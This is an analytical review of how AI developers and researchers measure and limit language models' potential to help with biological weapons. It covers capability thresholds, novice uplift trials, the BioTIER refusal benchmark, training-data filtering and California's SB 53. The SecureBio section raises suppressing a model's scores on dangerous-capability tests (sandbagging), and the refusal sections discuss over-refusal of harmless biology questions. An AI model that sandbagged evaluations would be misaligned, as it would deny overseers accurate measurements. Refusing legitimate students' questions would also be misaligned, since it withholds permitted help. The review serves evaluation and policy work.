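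Anthropic's argument that Mythos 5.1 has not crossed CB-2 rests mostly on the model's weak judgement, not on gaps in its factual knowledge. The evidence comes from exercises in which people worked with the model and from tests of computational design. Anthropic cites weak novel ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration and mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. Its November card for Mythos 5.2, quoted by Mowshowitz, similarly calls the model "highly capable of supporting literature review" but poorly calibrated about novelty. A model can therefore be very good with research papers and still fall short of CB-2.

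The decision has become harder with newer models. In June 2026, Anthropic called its verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic updated the threshold for novel weapons in August (*Risk Report*, 2026) and judged that neither Mythos 5.1 nor 5.2 crossed it. It still restricted access to dual-use research biology on Mythos 5 and 5.1, so the company may add safeguards even when a model does not cross the threshold.

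Mowshowitz asks what result would have changed the November verdict. MCNAIR agrees with the September verdict but objects that it relies too heavily on the subjective ratings of a few people. Possibly fewer than ten experts took part, and Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of these risks. These complaints are reasonable. Rare expertise is hard to quantify, but a developer can still say in advance which findings would affect its verdict, as Anthropic did when it set a limit on critical failures for the April protocol trial.

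### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon

OpenAI's "High" category is closer to CB-1 because it concerns novices. It covers models that could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", according to the definition reproduced on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents. In 2025, OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT agent* that it would treat the product of that name as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the product met the definition. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept the High classification for GPT-5.5.

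OpenAI rates each subject separately. In September, it described GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity (OpenAI, 2026), but that rating does not cover biology. Astra's reported biology scores come mainly from questions meant to require laboratory experience, plus one test based on published protocols.

These tests don't fit the definition of High very well. The definition is about what a novice could do with the model, but no novice takes part in the tests. In Scale AI and SecureBio's study, novices often did much worse than the models they were using.

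Google DeepMind uses an alert threshold as an early warning below its "Critical Capability Level". According to Marshall and colleagues, Google's reports placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both predate autumn 2026, below the critical level, but Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold. Google applied precautionary safeguards to both models. Marshall and colleagues don't describe the tests behind these ratings, so readers can't tell from their account whether textbook, paper-specific or laboratory-experience questions triggered the alert.

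Amazon's criteria also cover how well the model teaches, which a scale based on sources leaves out. Gupta and colleagues define expert-level instruction as comparable in accuracy, clarity and depth to that of an educator with a PhD and experience of teaching non-experts. By this standard, a good lesson on textbook chemistry might rate higher than a correct but unexplained tip from a laboratory. The researchers rate teaching separately from whether people's plans improve, which seems wise because the two diverged in their own trial.

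### SecureBio's ranking of evidence

SecureBio ranks evidence by method, from theoretical arguments at the bottom, through model tests and real-world trials, to actual incidents at the top. The ranking doesn't separate kinds of knowledge, so the second level includes textbook quizzes, difficult troubleshooting tests and long tasks that a model carries out on a computer. SecureBio does say that some of these tests are much more convincing than others, depending on how closely they match a realistic harm.

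A method also deserves its rank only if researchers used it well. SecureBio considers a trial with ten friends in a rented laboratory hardly better than an anecdote, and by early 2026 it thought that only Active Site's trial was large enough to count at the third level. Even an actual incident might be inconclusive, because investigators would have to work out whether the person could have succeeded without AI. SecureBio leaves demonstrations, such as a single alarming conversation with a model, out of the ranking because it sees them as a way to present evidence rather than a substitute for it.

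SecureBio, which develops question sets and so has an interest in defending them, acknowledges problems with them, including that a test can become less reliable once a company's decisions depend on it. Developers usually want high scores, but a company may prefer a low one if a high score would require costly safeguards. SecureBio writes that it is not hard to imagine a company suppressing its model's performance on a dangerous-capability test while the underlying ability keeps growing.

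Its most useful proposal is to look for "correlates of uplift". The term comes from vaccine research, where scientists use easily measured signs of immunity to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. Researchers would run a large laboratory trial, record how participants used the models, and identify which wrong answers led to failures. They would then test newer models on the same points. SecureBio and RAND did part of this in their recount of the DNA task, which found that 2026 models avoid several of the earlier mistakes.

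Researchers would still have to show that models' scores on such questions correlate with people's success when using the models. A single trial is weak evidence because it measures the effect of only one generation of models. Two or three trials, with the models in each answering the same questions, would be a much better basis for estimating uplift from scores alone.

### The Beam planning trial

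*Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial run before the company Reflection released Beam as an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Twenty people without scientific or technical backgrounds had five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical laboratory project. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. An expert graded the plans. The report's limitations section describes the trial as only one piece of evidence.

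Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the Kimi K3 average would be about 1.1 without one person who scored 56.

According to the report, the planning trial doesn't capture tacit knowledge, laboratory skill, troubleshooting or access to materials, and nobody checked whether the plans would work. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. The planning trial also had no internet-only group, so it could compare Beam with Kimi K3 but not measure how much either model improved on ordinary searching.

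Reflection concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. Judging by the scores, most complete beginners would probably not get far in five hours with Beam. But if none of ten people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26% (the one-sided 95% upper limit). People with more training or more time might do better.

Reflection rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, meaning that the model makes no material difference to the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Yet Beam scored 52% on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, while experts scored 21.1%. In 2025, Anthropic added safeguards partly because a model had beaten experts on that test. Reflection did not treat a similar result as an obstacle to release because other open models had done about as well.

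The companies reached different decisions partly because they used different baselines. Anthropic compared its model with the internet, and Reflection compared Beam with models that people could already download. Reflection's comparison makes sense for judging how much risk one more release adds, since people could still download Kimi K3 if Reflection withheld Beam. But if every developer reasons this way, the baseline rises with each release, which is the "boiling frog" problem.

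### Measuring the parts of a task separately

In a September 2026 review, Chan and colleagues propose that evaluators measure five parts of scientific work separately. The table matches each part with existing tests that come close to measuring it.

| Part of the work | Closest existing tests |
|---|---|
| Acquiring information | LitQA2 |
| Planning experiments | AISI's long-form tasks and developers' planning trials |
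| Troubleshooting | Virology Capabilities Test, TroubleshootingBench |
| Physical execution | Active Site's laboratory trial |
| Recovery from failure | Los Alamos pilot, which allowed second attempts |

These parts don't correspond to the three sources of knowledge, since someone whose experiment has failed might find the explanation in a textbook, a paper or a colleague's memory. Dividing the work into these parts would show where people get stuck, which a single success rate can't do. In Active Site's DNA task, for instance, many failures that looked like poor bench work came from choosing the wrong components.

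Recovery from a failed attempt seems to have the least evidence. In the Los Alamos pilot, four people with only the internet failed at their first attempt, and two of them had finished by the end of their second. Two people with o1 also failed at their first attempt, and one of them had finished by the end of the second. These results give no sign that o1 helped people recover, but the pilot was far too small to rule this out.

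Chan and colleagues also want separate results for different kinds of users. Testing users with three levels of training on five parts of the work would give 15 comparisons, so false positives would be likely without a correction like the one in OpenAI's 2024 trial. Researchers would need large samples or a few comparisons chosen in advance, and either would make these already expensive trials harder to run.

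### Refusals graded by harm

Once a developer decides that a model needs safeguards, it has to choose which questions the model should refuse. Marshall and colleagues at SecureBio published BioTIER in July 2026 to test those refusals. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, and reviewers had to agree on each one. BioTIER sorts the prompts by potential harm, not by where someone could find the answer.

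| Set | Prompts | Recommended access |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Refuse general users, and exclude the content from training data |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Verified scientists only |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

Grading information by the harm it could cause and grading it by its source can give opposite results. If a published paper contains a dangerous detail, grading by harm could rate that detail high-risk, while grading by source could rate it low-risk because it is already public.

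| | Little potential for harm | Great potential for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Printed in the annual report | Opening hours | The vault code |
| Known only from working there | How to open a sticky drawer | An unrecorded fault in the alarm |

A scale based on source would group the vault code with the opening hours, because both are in the report, and the sticky drawer with the faulty alarm, because only staff know about them. A scale based on harm would group the code with the alarm. Deciding what a chatbot should refuse requires knowing about harm, but estimating how much the chatbot adds also requires knowing what people could find without it.

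The two scales overlap somewhat in BioTIER. Its Related Biology set includes commonly known information about risky topics, which Marshall and colleagues think a model should never refuse to give. A question can therefore belong in the permitted set partly because its answer is widely known. This is sensible because refusing to repeat well-known facts would inconvenience many students and provide little protection.

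BioTIER reports refusals of risky prompts separately from answers to harmless ones. A model that refused everything would get 398 of the 542 prompts right, or 73%, but be useless to a biology student. The test also contains a higher share of risky prompts than ordinary use, since Marshall and colleagues consider only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge to be high-risk.

Anthropic's rules for general users of Claude Fable 5 were based on the subject of a question rather than the source of the knowledge. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, but kept blocking dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology. A rule based on subject is easier to apply because a filter can often recognise a question's topic but can't easily determine whether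 the answer is in a textbook. However, such a rule may block elementary questions in a restricted subject.

Anthropic also varies access by user. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. BioTIER's middle set is similarly open to verified scientists but not to the general public.

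### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by excluding it from the training data. Marshall and colleagues recommend this only for BioTIER's highest-risk set, so that models keep the rest of biology. Reflection used less specific filters on Beam's training data. They removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information, and the company plans to add filters for individual kinds of harm.

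Filtering training data should work better on rare knowledge than on textbook knowledge. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the documents that contain a certain fact. If the fact appears in only one paper, the filter will probably remove it. If it appears on 1,000 web pages, about ten copies will remain. Knowledge from laboratory experience could be anywhere between these cases, depending on how often people have written about it.

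A model with web search may still find a paper that was filtered out of its training data, or might work out the missing fact from others. Chan and colleagues point to a model of DNA sequences whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans. Researchers later restored a modest amount of the related ability through further training. The review concludes that filtering alone is insufficient.

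### California's exclusion for public information

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model contributes to mass casualties by giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that a model outputs if the information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). This exclusion affects which risks developers must assess, but the law doesn't specify what models must refuse.

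The exclusion clearly covers textbook facts and clearly does not cover unwritten laboratory experience, but obscure papers are harder to place. Read literally, "publicly accessible" includes any paper that anyone can read in a library or buy from the publisher, even if almost nobody would find it. A more practical reading includes a paper only if the people the law is concerned about could realistically find and obtain it. The literal reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, and it is easier to apply because it doesn't require guessing how well those people can search.

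But a developer that followed the literal reading and left out every risk involving a published fact could miss much of the uplift that a beginner gets from a model. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, novices with models were much more accurate than novices without them, even though both groups could search the internet. Some of that gain probably came from information that was already public.

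The words "substantially similar form" limit this problem. A paragraph that a model repeats from a paper is already available in that form. But if the model combines ten papers into a plan for one person's equipment, or uses a photograph of the user's own experiment to explain what went wrong, its answer may not exist anywhere else. A test that asks for one fact from one paper may therefore measure mostly excluded information, while planning and troubleshooting tests come closer to measuring the help that the law covers.

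A developer also can't use the exclusion to argue that information is harmless because another company's model already provides it. This differs from Reflection's comparison of Beam with other open-weight models. Developers can also use broader definitions than the law requires. Anthropic's compliance framework, which covers the California law, uses the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. As worded in the September card, both depend on how much the model can help, with no exception for help based on published information.
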